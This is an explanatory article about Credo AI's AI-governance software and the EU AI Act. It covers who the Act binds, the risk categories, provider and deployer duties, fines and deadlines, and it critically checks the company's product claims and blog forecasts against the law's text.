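# Credo AI and compliance with the EU AI Act

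## Credo AI and what the EU AI Act requires

Credo AI is a Californian company that sells software for AI governance, the work of keeping track of an organisation's AI systems, their risks and the rules that apply to them. Navrina Singh and Eli Chen founded it in 2020. When the company had raised its first $5.5 million, AIwire (2021) reported that Singh had spent about twenty years on products at Microsoft and Qualcomm and that Chen had led engineering work at Netflix and Twitter. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Credo AI*, lists the company's markets as financial services, insurance, healthcare, government and retail. Credo AI's customers include Mastercard, Northrop Grumman and Booz Allen Hamilton, according to Pulse 2.0's *Credo AI*, a report on a later $21 million funding round. Customers use the software's AI Registry to keep an inventory of use cases, each of which is one AI system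 applied to one purpose. Modules called Policy Packs then set out what a law, a standard or an internal policy requires of each use case.

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. Most governments had settled for ethics guidelines and recommendations. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules instead.

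Those rules also apply to companies outside Europe, which is why an American vendor has a stake in them. Article 2 in the AGORA database's full text of the law, *EU AI Act* (2024), covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output inside it. A Chicago firm that ranks job applicants on its own servers and sends the rankings to a client in Paris falls under the Act even if it has no office in Europe.

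In a March 2024 press release, Credo AI (2024) quoted Singh as saying that the law would bind "any company that is doing business in the EU". That description is both too broad and too narrow. The Act places no obligations on a shoe exporter that uses no AI, but it could bind the Chicago firm even if that firm had no European office or sales staff. On its page about the Act, Credo AI also says the law covers every high-risk system that an EU provider develops, wherever customers deploy it. Article 2 does not go that far, because a system built in Munich but sold and used only in Brazil is not on the EU market.

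### Four risk categories, and separate rules for models

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use. The European Commission describes four categories in its published answers to companies' questions.

Article 5 bans a short list of practices. One is using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act allows high-risk systems, subject to detailed duties. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under the EU laws in Annex I, or if it has a use named in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, and names particular uses within each. The Commission is explicit that a system must match one of those uses. Credo AI's page gives only the areas,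 which could lead a school to think that its timetabling software is high-risk. The provider of a system with a named use can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system poses no significant risk and, for example, performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system anyway. Systems that profile people, including many hiring and credit tools, cannot be exempted.

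The main requirement for chatbots is that people must be told they are dealing with a machine. All remaining systems, such as spam filters, are minimal-risk. While preparing its proposal, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this category.

The risk categories can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and applicants must also be told that they are dealing with an AI. Under Article 4, every provider and deployer must attend to its staff's AI literacy, even for minimal-risk systems.

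The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the large models on which other companies build products. A provider must keep technical documentation, give product builders the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes "systemic risk", and the provider must also test the model against attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A company that buys its employees licences for a GPAI model has none of these duties. For most of the banks and insurers in Credo AI's market, the GPAI chapter therefore matters mainly for the documents they can expect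 from a supplier.

### Provider or deployer

A company's duties for a high-risk system depend on its role, which is determined separately for each system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work.

A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own loan desk is the system's provider, because the Act counts a first use "for own use" as putting a system into service. The bank is also the system's deployer. If it buys a CV-screening tool from a software company, it is only the deployer of that tool.

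The bank can take on a provider's duties without writing any code. As the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in its guide for deployers, this happens when a deployer meets the tests in Article 25(1). A deployer can meet them by putting its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, such as when an HR department uses a general chatbot to rank applicants. An inventory of AI systems is therefore not much help in complying with the Act unless it records the company's role in each.

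The difference in workload is large:

| Subject | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Run a continuous process over the system's life: identify risks, reduce them, test against measures fixed beforehand (Article 9) | Suspend use and alert the provider and the authority if the system presents a risk |
| Data | Use relevant, representative training and test data; look for bias and correct it (Article 10) | Keep input data relevant and representative, where it controls them |
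| Technical documentation | Write the file that Annex IV describes before sale and keep it current (Article 11) | No equivalent |
| Logs | Build in automatic recording of events (Article 12) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Information | Supply instructions covering purpose, accuracy and known risks (Article 13) | Follow the instructions |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Assign competent, trained people with authority to do so |
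| Accuracy and security | Reach an appropriate level, declare the accuracy, resist attacks (Article 15) | Monitor operation and report serious incidents |
| Quality management | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and accountability (Article 17) | No equivalent |
| People affected | No equivalent in these articles | Tell workers before using the system on them; tell people when it helps decide about them |

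Public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy most Annex III systems (Article 27).

Much of what the Act requires of providers is documentation, which is easy to check for. Requirements that depend on qualitative terms are harder to assess. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative", and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for any of these. Software can show that a hiring tool's provider uploaded a bias test, but a person has to judge whether the test was good enough for that tool and those applicants.

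Credo AI's list includes most of the same duties, but it addresses organisations "building or using" AI and does not consistently separate the duties by role. For example, it includes CE marking, which is the responsibility of a hiring tool's provider, not of a company that only uses the tool. The list also includes registering "all use cases" in the EU database, but the Act requires registration only for high-risk systems and for Annex III systems that the provider has concluded are not high-risk.

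### Who checks, and against what

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, usually without an outside inspector.

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, Article 43(2) prescribes "internal control", meaning that the provider checks its own compliance. The provider verifies that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that design and monitoring match the documentation. The systems that Credo AI's customers are most likely to have, for hiring, credit and insurance, fall under this procedure.

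The remaining area is biometrics, where a provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. If these do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, a notified body must be involved, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 43*. That body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and its certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years. For products under Annex I, such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added.

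After passing the assessment, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other seven areas if self-checking proves too weak.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act's general wording lacks. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them for the high-risk requirements. Under Article 40, once the EU's Official Journal has cited such a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act's requirements as far as the standard covers them. Providers may ignore the standards, but must then show by their own means that they comply. Credo AI advertises support for frameworks from NIST, the American standards institute, and from ISO, its international counterpart.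 Following these frameworks may be good practice, but a framework brings the presumption only if the Official Journal cites it as a harmonised standard for the Act.

### Fines and dates

The Act sets three maximum fines. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists the two highest as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including nearly everything in the table above. The lowest, €7.5 million or 1%, applies to giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to notified bodies or national authorities. Credo AI's page states the 3% and 1% tiers correctly.

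For a large company, the maximum fine is the higher of the two figures, so the percentage applies in the upper tiers once turnover passes €500 million. At a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fines are €140 million, €60 million and €20 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, extended this relief to slightly larger "small mid-caps" in the two lower tiers. The Commission can fine providers of GPAI models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

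Buyers of compliance software tend to give the 1% tier of fines less attention than it deserves. Even a well-organized evidence file can expose a company to a fine if it contains a wrong statement and an authority asks for it. The company has to pay the fine regardless of who supplied the software.

As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply in stages:

- 2 February 2025: the prohibitions and the AI literacy duty
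- 2 August 2025: the duties for GPAI models and the rules on governance
- 2 August 2026: the duties for Annex III high-risk systems and the transparency rules
- 2 August 2027: the duties for high-risk systems in Annex I products

The AI Omnibus has since postponed both start dates for the high-risk duties. High-risk systems already on the market by their start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities have a separate deadline.

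### What a vendor can sell

A company like Credo AI can offer information about the law, such as explanations, forecasts and a view on whether a given tool is high-risk. Anyone may do this, and the customer bears the consequences if the view is wrong. The company can also sell software that organises evidence by listing the requirements for each use case and letting customers attach the documents that address them. This is useful to a bank with several hundred AI systems, because the Act largely requires organisations to write things down and keep them up to date.

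Under the EU AI Act, the provider makes the legally valid finding of compliance for most Annex III systems, signing the declaration of conformity and taking responsibility for it. Where the law requires an outside assessment, a notified body must issue its certificate before the provider signs. National authorities can later demand the evidence and reach a different conclusion. Deployers receive no such finding because the Act has no conformity assessment for their duties under Article 26, but an authority may ask them to prove that they comply.

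Credo AI does not present itself as a notified body. It would need an EU country's authorisation to become one, and Article 31 bars notified bodies from consultancy that compromises their independence, which is hard to reconcile with Credo AI's business of helping companies prepare. The company describes its role inconsistently. On its page about the Act, it offers to "support" customers "in preparing", which is accurate. Elsewhere it describes Policy Packs as checklists "to ensure your AI systems are responsible, safe, and compliant". A completed checklist cannot ensure this, though it can present the evidence to the person who has to sign.

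## Commentary and first products before the law was agreed, to December 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when Credo AI was about a year old, and invited comments. It had received 304 by the 6 August deadline, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings. No comment from Credo AI has come to light, nor has any other statement the company made about the proposal that year.

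Credo AI's earliest known mention of the Act is in the April 2022 press release for its governance platform (Credo AI, 2022). The release named the Act once, in a sentence about rules "on the horizon" that also covered a New York City bill on bias audits for hiring software. The company offered a "gap analysis" against existing and upcoming regulations but did not describe what the Act would require. Most of the release was about testing. Customers could import results from Credo AI Lens, the company's open-source assessment tool, and the platform would turn them into risk scores for fairness, performance, privacy and security. Detailed commentary on the law followed in spring 2023, after ChatGPT had made general-purpose models a topic in the negotiations.

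### Forecasts in April 2023

The Commission's draft needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The three institutions disagreed about general-purpose AI. Evi Fuelle described their positions in *How Businesses can Prepare for the EU AI Act* (2023), a post on Credo AI's blog.

The Commission's draft classified systems by intended purpose, so a model with no fixed purpose fell outside the high-risk rules unless somebody adapted it for a high-risk use. Fuelle described this as an exemption clause for general-purpose developers in Article 28. She was right about the effect, but "exemption clause" suggests that the Commission had considered such models and chosen to exempt them. In the side-by-side texts on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, only Parliament's version defines "general purpose AI system".

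In December 2022 the Council proposed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but only once an implementing act had specified how. That act would follow a consultation and an impact assessment. Fuelle interpreted this as the Council postponing the question, which is fair.

Parliament had not yet settled its text, but Fuelle expected it to make model developers test for foreseeable risks and against standards of safety, performance and quality. Fuelle also expected firms building products on the models to have to write documentation similar to a "model card", a short public description of a model's abilities and limits. Parliament's committees adopted their version four weeks later. According to a summary by the law firm Fieldfisher, the new Article 28b required both testing and documentation, but it made the model's provider write the documentation, so that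 downstream firms could meet their own obligations. Providers would also have to register their models in an EU database, follow standards on energy use, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used to train generative models, none of which Fuelle had predicted.

She advised both model makers, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, and firms building on such models, such as Jasper and Copy.ai, to start preparing. This was good advice for the model makers, since the final Act gave them duties of their own, but it was too general for the other firms to act on. The maker of a marketing copy generator would mainly have to think about transparency, since Annex III does not list that use, whereas a company building a CV screener on the same model would face the full set of high-risk duties.

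Fuelle's forecasts about timing were fairly accurate. She expected Parliament to vote on 26 April, and the committees voted on 11 May. She expected the Act to be "finalized by December of 2023 at the latest". Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December, but technical details remained open, and the Act came into force only in August 2024, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. Fuelle also thought the law could be enforceable "as soon as 2025". That was true of the prohibitions, which applied from February 2025, but even under the original timetable, the rules for a bank's credit-scoring system were due to apply a year and a half later.

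Fuelle's forecast about liability failed because the Commission later withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive. The proposal, made in September 2022, was meant to help people sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Fuelle wrote that the directive "will use" the AI Act's definitions, so that a breach of the Act would also raise a company's risk of being held liable for damage.

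The directive never became law. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, Parliament's internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary. The Commission listed it for withdrawal in February 2025 because it had concluded that the governments were unlikely to agree. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a post on a private international law blog. Fuelle described the proposal's purpose correctly but presented a pending bill as a settled part of her readers' legal risk.

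### The May 2023 FAQ

A month later, Credo AI published a factsheet for businesses, Fuelle's *What is the EU AI Act?* (2023). Several of its answers do not match any of the drafts then under negotiation.

Fuelle's list of the responsibilities a company might have, depending on its system's risk, began with a certificate stating that a notified body had assessed the system. Few of the systems in Credo AI's market would have needed one. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Reading Version of the Current Draft of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) merges Parliament's amendments into the Commission's draft. Its Article 43(2) already prescribes internal control for seven of the eight Annex III areas, as the adopted Act does, so the maker of a hiring tool, for example, would have assessed its own tool.

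A reader who used the list to plan a budget would have set money aside for an outside auditor, although Fuelle wrote "could include" and her table of penalties has providers performing the assessment themselves. In October, Credo AI's launch post for its Readiness Pack still referred readers to the FAQ for "a complete list of possible requirements". By then, Ehrik Aldana (2023) had correctly written in *Kickstart Your Journey*, on the same blog, that high-risk systems only "sometimes" needed an external auditor.

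The FAQ is wrong about limited-risk systems such as chatbots. Fuelle wrote that "limited or minimal risk systems" might need a conformity assessment before sale, but draft Article 43 applied only to high-risk systems. The FAQ also contradicts itself about minimal-risk systems such as spam filters, giving them transparency obligations in one place and "no requirements" in another.

She also told readers that whether a company was in scope depended largely on whether its AI was high-risk. In the drafts, however, scope depended on where a provider sold the system and where people used its output. A chatbot's provider, for example, was in scope but had a lighter duty.

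### Which fines applied to what

The institutions also disagreed about penalties, and Credo AI's figures depended on which draft its staff were using. The table gives the maximum fines, each the higher of a fixed sum or a share of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The December figures come from Credo AI's post on the final deal, Fuelle and Gamboa's *EU AI Act Political Agreement* (2023).

| Breach | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Agreement, December 2023 |
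|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | €30m or 6% | €40m or 7% | €35m or 7% |
| Data requirements (Article 10) | €30m or 6% | €20m or 4% | €15m or 3% |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | €20m or 4% | €20m or 4% | €15m or 3% |
| Most other duties | €20m or 4% | €10m or 2% | €15m or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €10m or 2% | €5m or 1% | €7.5m or 1.5% |

In the May FAQ, Fuelle correctly applied the Commission's figures, including the higher fine for breaches of the data requirements, but left out the lowest tier of fines. She also did not indicate that the amounts were in dispute, although elsewhere she discussed the changes that Parliament's committees had just made for foundation models.

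By September the blog had switched to Parliament's figures. Aldana now made the stronger claim that misclassifying a use case, and so avoiding its obligations, "can result in maximum penalties" of €40 million or 7% of global revenue. In Parliament's text, that maximum applied only to banned practices.

Under Parliament's text, a provider who thought that its Annex III system posed no significant risk had to notify the national authority and give reasons, and the authority then had three months to object. A provider who misclassified its system and put it on the market before that deadline was subject to "fines pursuant to Article 71". Parliament did not say which tier of Article 71 it meant, but it was probably the one for all duties without a specific fine, with a maximum of €10 million or 2%. If the system also breached the data or information requirements, the maximum would be €20 million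 or 4%.

For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, Aldana's figure comes to €70 million and the more likely one to €20 million. His figure would be right for a company that had classed a banned system, such as software that infers employees' emotions, as a permitted one, but his post was about sorting ordinary business software into risk categories. In October Credo AI repeated the €40 million figure more carefully, as the maximum cost of non-compliance in general, and added that the penalties were "still being negotiated".

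### The AI Registry

Aldana's post advertised the AI Registry, which Credo AI had put on general sale on 27 July 2023. The product shows a company which AI systems it uses and who is responsible for them, which many large companies do not know. It works in three steps.

1. The customer registers each use case, entering the type of model, its purpose, where it will run and other details. Susannah Shattuck (2023), in *AI Registry*, adds that the Registry connects to MLflow, a tool that data scientists use to keep track of their models, so that models in development show up as well.
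2. The software suggests a risk category under the draft Act on the basis of those details, and the customer selects one. It also suggests risks and business effects, which the customer's risk staff can accept or adjust.
3. The software recommends Policy Packs for the chosen category, and the customer works through their requirements.

Suppose a bank registers a tool that ranks job applicants. The stated purpose is recruitment, so the Registry should suggest "high-risk" and a pack with the matching duties. If the personnel department registers a general chatbot as a writing aid and recruiters later use it to rank applicants, the Registry would suggest a lower category and a much shorter checklist, based on the purpose entered. The category and checklist therefore depend on the first form, and on somebody updating it when the use changes.

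The draft the product relied on was also still changing. Parliament wanted Annex III uses to count as high-risk only if they posed a significant risk of harm, which is hard to judge from a form. Aldana acknowledged that the definitions could change and wrote that the suggestions were based on the latest text.

Credo AI's sales argument went further than the draft law. Shattuck gave the Act as an example of regulations that require organisations to maintain a list of their AI uses, and the company wrote in its press release that such a registry was "becoming essential to ensuring compliance". Draft Article 51, in the version Bird & Bird assembled, required providers to enter their high-risk systems in an EU database. The same duty applied to deployers that were public authorities or "gatekeepers", the EU's term for the largest online platforms. Other deployers could register voluntarily. The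 article did not require a private bank to keep an inventory of all its AI, though a bank with hundreds of systems would probably need one to find those that were high-risk.

### The Readiness Pack and its score

On 11 October 2023 Credo AI (2023) announced the EU AI Act Readiness Pack, a product built specifically around the Act. Negotiators were still two months from a deal. According to its press release, the company had "translated the core, generally applicable elements" of the drafts: risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and transparency. Customers could also consult the company's own experts.

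The pack starts from the Registry. The customer registers a use case and sees its risk category, then receives a list of requirements for that category. In Credo AI's *Introducing EU AI Act Readiness*, the product page, these requirements take the form of yes/no questions. The answers produce a list of gaps and a readiness score, which is the percentage of requirements met:

readiness score = requirements met ÷ requirements listed × 100

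In a hypothetical example, a software company wants to sell a CV-screening tool in the EU. The pack lists 40 requirements and the team answers yes to 30 of them, for a score of 75%. If one of the ten missing items is the conformity assessment, the company could not lawfully put the tool on the market once the high-risk rules applied. The same would be true with a score of 97.5%, if the conformity assessment were the only item missing.

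A simple percentage gives every item the same weight, so it can also rank systems in the wrong order. For example, one tool may lack ten documents that a competent employee could write in a month. Another may lack only one item, because it rejects older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones and nobody knows how to fix that. The second tool scores higher even though it is further from being ready to sell.

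The score also depends on the length of the list. If the negotiators had added ten duties in November, the first company's score would have fallen from 30 out of 40, or 75%, to 30 out of 50, or 60%, with no change to the tool.

The list of gaps can still show a manager who has never read the draft which documents are missing, which is probably more useful than the number. Credo AI's claims at launch were mostly modest. It offered a way to "begin tracking" readiness in its press release and wrote about preparing in its launch post. On its product page, however, it promises a list of "all of the things that still need to be done" to comply, which a checklist of core elements from an unfinished law could not provide.

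The launch post, like the company's other 2023 blog posts, has a disclaimer below it saying that the information is not legal advice and that "it is your sole responsibility to consult an attorney". This is a normal precaution and fits a product meant for preparation, but it fits less well with Aldana's statement that the Registry told customers which obligations applied to their use case, since a company would otherwise ask its lawyer to work that out. The disclaimer covers the information in the posts. If the software itself gave a wrong category, what a customer could claim would depend on the contract.

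### Earlier tools

Credo AI called the pack "first-of-its-kind" in the press release and, in the launch post, the first AI governance product "tailor-made" for preparing for the Act. Others had been working on the same problem for at least a year and a half.

In March 2022, Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022) posted *capAI*, a 91-page procedure for carrying out a conformity assessment in line with the proposed Act. Van Schaik (2023), a computer science student in Leiden, then turned it into open-source software, described in *CompAI*, a bachelor's thesis dated 26 June 2023. The software leads users through capAI's review of a system from design to retirement and produces an internal review record, a summary datasheet and a public scorecard. Van Schaik worked mainly from the Commission's 2021 text. Industry professionals who reviewed the tool found it useful but wanted it to require less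 knowledge of the Act. The tool had a similar purpose to Credo AI's pack and came out more than three months earlier.

The evidence on commercial rivals is weaker. The Swedish company anch.AI launched a governance platform in March 2022 and promised to add "EU regulation assessments" later that year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anch.AI launches free Ethical Governance Platform* (2022). It is unclear whether it delivered them on time. In the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, *Enzai EU AI Act Compliance Framework* describes a very similar product from the company Enzai, with questions that lead from risk classification to a full conformity assessment. The entry is undated, so it is not evidence of who was first. The catalogue also lists an "EU AI Act Readiness Assessment" by the British Standards Institution, dated 11 September 2023, a month before Credo AI's launch, though this looks more like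 an assessment service than a software product.

The broad claim is false because CompAI, which was software for the same law, came earlier. Credo AI may still have been the first company to put such a product on general sale, as none of these rivals' dates rules that out.

### The December agreement and the claim about 2018

Fuelle and Lucía Gamboa published their account of the political agreement on 21 December 2023, thirteen days after the deal. It is the most reliable of the year's posts. Its risk categories and top two penalty tiers match the adopted law, and its description of the duties for general-purpose models is close. The lowest penalty tier later fell from 1.5% to 1% of turnover. Fuelle and Gamboa expected the law to be published in spring 2024, but it did not appear until July.

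They made some mistakes that could matter to a customer. They wrote that the transparency provisions would apply after twelve months. The adopted Act set that period for the rules on general-purpose models, and two years for the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. Their list of exemptions also appears to include law enforcement, which is one of the eight high-risk areas in Annex III. Credo AI sells to governments, so some of its readers may have worked for the police.

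Fuelle and Gamboa also wrote in the post that Credo AI was proud to have contributed to the Act "since its inception" by giving input in 2018 to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of outside specialists the Commission had appointed to advise it. But Credo AI has said, in the Registry press release and elsewhere, that it was founded in 2020.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) went out for public consultation on 18 December that year. Someone who later joined Credo AI could have commented, but no evidence has surfaced that anyone did. The speaker biography in AGA's *Navrina Singh* mentions the founder's earlier jobs and her seat on a World Economic Forum council on AI, but not the EU group. Fuelle and Gamboa did not explain the date. As written, the claim cannot be true of the company, and whether it is true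 of one of its staff is unknown. The group was in any case drafting voluntary ethics guidelines at the time, more than two years before the Commission proposed the Act.

The second half of the same sentence, about "constructive discussions" with the Commission and Parliament, is more believable. Fuelle had written in April 2023 about several days of meetings in Brussels, and Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, spoke at a Credo AI event that November. The company evidently had access to people who were writing the law, but neither post mentions a provision that changed as a result.

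## From adoption to the first obligations, 2024 to August 2025

On 13 March 2024 the European Parliament approved the text that negotiators had agreed in December. Credo AI relaunched its platform the next day as "GRC for AI". GRC stands for governance, risk and compliance, a label for software that large companies have long used to track legal duties and internal controls.

Credo AI called the vote a "ratification" in its press release and told customers in its release notes, *Triggers & Actions, EU AI Act Compliance Resources, and Streamlined User Experience* (2024), that the law was already "officially on the books". Both statements were premature, because the Council had not yet adopted the Act and the Official Journal did not publish it until 12 July. The mistake probably did customers no harm, since the substance of the Act did not change after the vote.

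### The features of GRC for AI

The main addition to the 2023 AI Registry automated what happens after an employee registers a use case. A customer's governance team writes rules that link an answer on the intake form to a step in the software. For example, if an employee enters "recruitment" as the purpose, a rule can mark the use case as high-risk, assign a lawyer to review it and attach a Policy Pack. Since the December update described in Credo AI's *Release Notes* (2024), a use case keeps the highest risk category that any answer triggers. This is the safer default, but it only helps with uses covered by a rule.

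Credo AI Assist uses a language model to draft a use case's description and other registry entries from documents the customer uploads. It also suggests risks, and controls for each risk. *Introducing Credo AI Assist* (Aldana and Eisenberg, 2024) announced this opt-in feature two weeks before the relaunch. Aldana and Eisenberg wanted it to take over data entry and leave the decisions to people. That is sensible, but a description drafted from a vendor's brochure will still be no more accurate than the brochure.

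Each use case also got a Governance Plan, which shows its risks, countermeasures, legal requirements, responsible people and due dates in one place. A new use case has the status "intake" until an administrator changes it to "governance".

The redesigned intake included a ready-made questionnaire on the EU AI Act. Stewart and Shattuck wrote in *Introducing Governance, Risk and Compliance (GRC) for AI* (2024) that the questionnaire would identify which use cases the Act covered and which requirements applied to each. They said new Policy Packs would then help customers gather "the evidence needed to prove compliance".

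Credo AI did not keep its website as current as its product. On its page about the Act, the company gives the July publication date but further down still promises Policy Packs for "when the final text of the EU AI Act is published". An undated page on its regulatory expertise lists fines of up to 6% of global revenue, the figure the Commission proposed in 2021.

### What Articles 9 and 17 require

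Credo AI said in the press release that it had built the new features to "mirror the workflows articulated in the EU AI Act", including Article 9 on risk management and Article 17 on quality management. Both articles bind only providers of high-risk systems.

The comparison partly holds for Article 9, because the article describes a sequence of steps. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, take account of what it learns after the sale, and adopt measures. A risk register can record all of this, and due dates help with the regular reviews.

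But the provider must remove or reduce a risk through the system's design, as far as is technically feasible, before it relies on controls for what is left or on informing or training the deployer. A list of suggested controls does not replace redesigning a model. The provider also has to do the testing itself and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A platform can do less to meet Article 17. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists thirteen elements of a quality management system. Governance Plans could help with some of them, such as record-keeping and the division of responsibilities. Others are part of an engineering department's daily practice: design control, quality assurance during development, procedures for collecting and labelling data, and the resources for this work. A platform can store the labelling procedure, but managers have to make sure data labellers follow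 it. A Governance Plan also covers only one use case, whereas Article 17 concerns the provider's whole organisation.

A bank or other financial institution that complies with the EU's financial rules on internal governance has already met most of Article 17. It only has to add risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

Stewart and Shattuck acknowledged that compliance is "more than just checking a box". Credo AI's short guide for businesses, *The EU Act Enterprise Guide*, improved on the 2023 FAQ. Its web page mentions the Act's publication in July 2024. The guide correctly stated that a business's duties would depend on its role, such as provider, deployer or importer, and on how the AI was used and how risky that use was.

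### The questionnaire and the five packs

Credo AI's product took account of a company's role under the Act by 2 February 2025, when the prohibitions and the AI literacy duty began to apply. According to *Navigating the EU AI Act Regulatory Obligations One Step at a Time* (Rovilos and Gamboa, 2025), a customer's answers for each use case establish whether the use is prohibited, what role the company has and whether the system is high-risk. The software then recommends from five Policy Packs, which cover high-risk providers, high-risk deployers, technical documentation, transparency requirements and GPAI models.

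Rovilos and Gamboa's post makes the prohibitions sound stricter than they are. It describes live facial recognition by police in public spaces as "strictly forbidden", but Article 5, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows it for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. The police normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. The post also omits the medical and safety exception to the ban on emotion recognition at work. A questionnaire with the same omissions would label some lawful systems as prohibited, but the post does not include the wording of Credo AI's questionnaire.

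### A CV-screening tool from Denver to Stuttgart

Suppose a company in Denver sells a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 based on their CVs and shows recruiters the fifty with the highest scores. The company built the tool on another firm's large language model. A machine manufacturer in Stuttgart buys a licence.

None of the prohibitions covers this. The Denver company is the provider because it sells the tool in the EU under its own name, and the manufacturer is the deployer. Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications", so the tool is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

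Rovilos and Gamboa do not list the requirements in each pack, so the table is inferred from the packs' names and the Act.

| Policy Pack | Denver vendor | Stuttgart employer |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk providers | Needed | Not needed, unless it rebrands or substantially modifies the tool |
| High-risk deployers | Not needed for selling the tool | Needed |
| Technical documentation | Needed | Probably not needed |
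| Transparency requirements | Needed if applicants talk to a chatbot or the tool generates content | Probably not needed for screening CVs |
| GPAI models | Not needed, unless it becomes a model provider | Not needed |

The name "transparency requirements" could mislead the employer. According to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, the transparency rules in Article 50 concern an employer mainly when it publishes deepfakes or certain AI-generated texts. The employer's duty to tell applicants about the screening tool comes from Article 26, so it presumably belongs in the deployer pack.

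Answering the form's high-risk question requires a lawyer. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment.

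The Denver company's scoring should not qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks, even though a recruiter makes the decision. The scores determine which fifty people the recruiter sees, and scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling, which rules out the exemption. Under the Commission's later draft guidelines, as summarised in McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human involvement alone does not change the classification either.

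A simpler tool would be harder to classify, such as one that only checks whether each applicant has attached a required welding certificate and sets incomplete applications aside. The task is narrow, but it could decide the outcome for a qualified welder whose scan was unreadable, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about the classification. If the form has only a yes/no question about "narrow procedural tasks", whoever fills it in has to settle that disagreement.

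### After the last box

Even if both companies have completed every item on their checklists, the Denver company still needs a tool that passes its tests. If the tool shortlists 240 of 1,000 male applicants and 180 of 1,000 female applicants in a test, a woman's chance of selection is 18% ÷ 24% = 75% of a man's. The tool fails if the company had set a minimum of 80%, and passes if it had set 70%. A checklist can establish that a threshold exists, but the Act does not give the number. The company has to choose it, defend it to an authority and repair the model if it falls short.

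The company must then carry out the conformity assessment itself, sign the declaration, affix the CE marking and register the tool. As a non-EU provider, it must also appoint a representative in the EU under Article 22. After the sale, it must monitor the tool and report serious incidents, generally within fifteen days.

The manufacturer's remaining work is mostly with people. Article 26 of the AI Act requires it to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses a high-risk system on those workers, following any German rules on how to do so. It also has to tell applicants that the system is being used on them. The software can record which recruiter oversees the tool, but the manufacturer has to give her enough time to look beyond the first fifty candidates.

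A rejected applicant may also have a right to an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, describes this right. The manufacturer can give a useful explanation only if the Denver company designed the tool to produce reasons that a recruiter can understand.

### The duties for general-purpose models

The fifth pack covers a different group of companies. Since 2 August 2025, anyone who puts a new GPAI model on the EU market has had the duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

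- keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request
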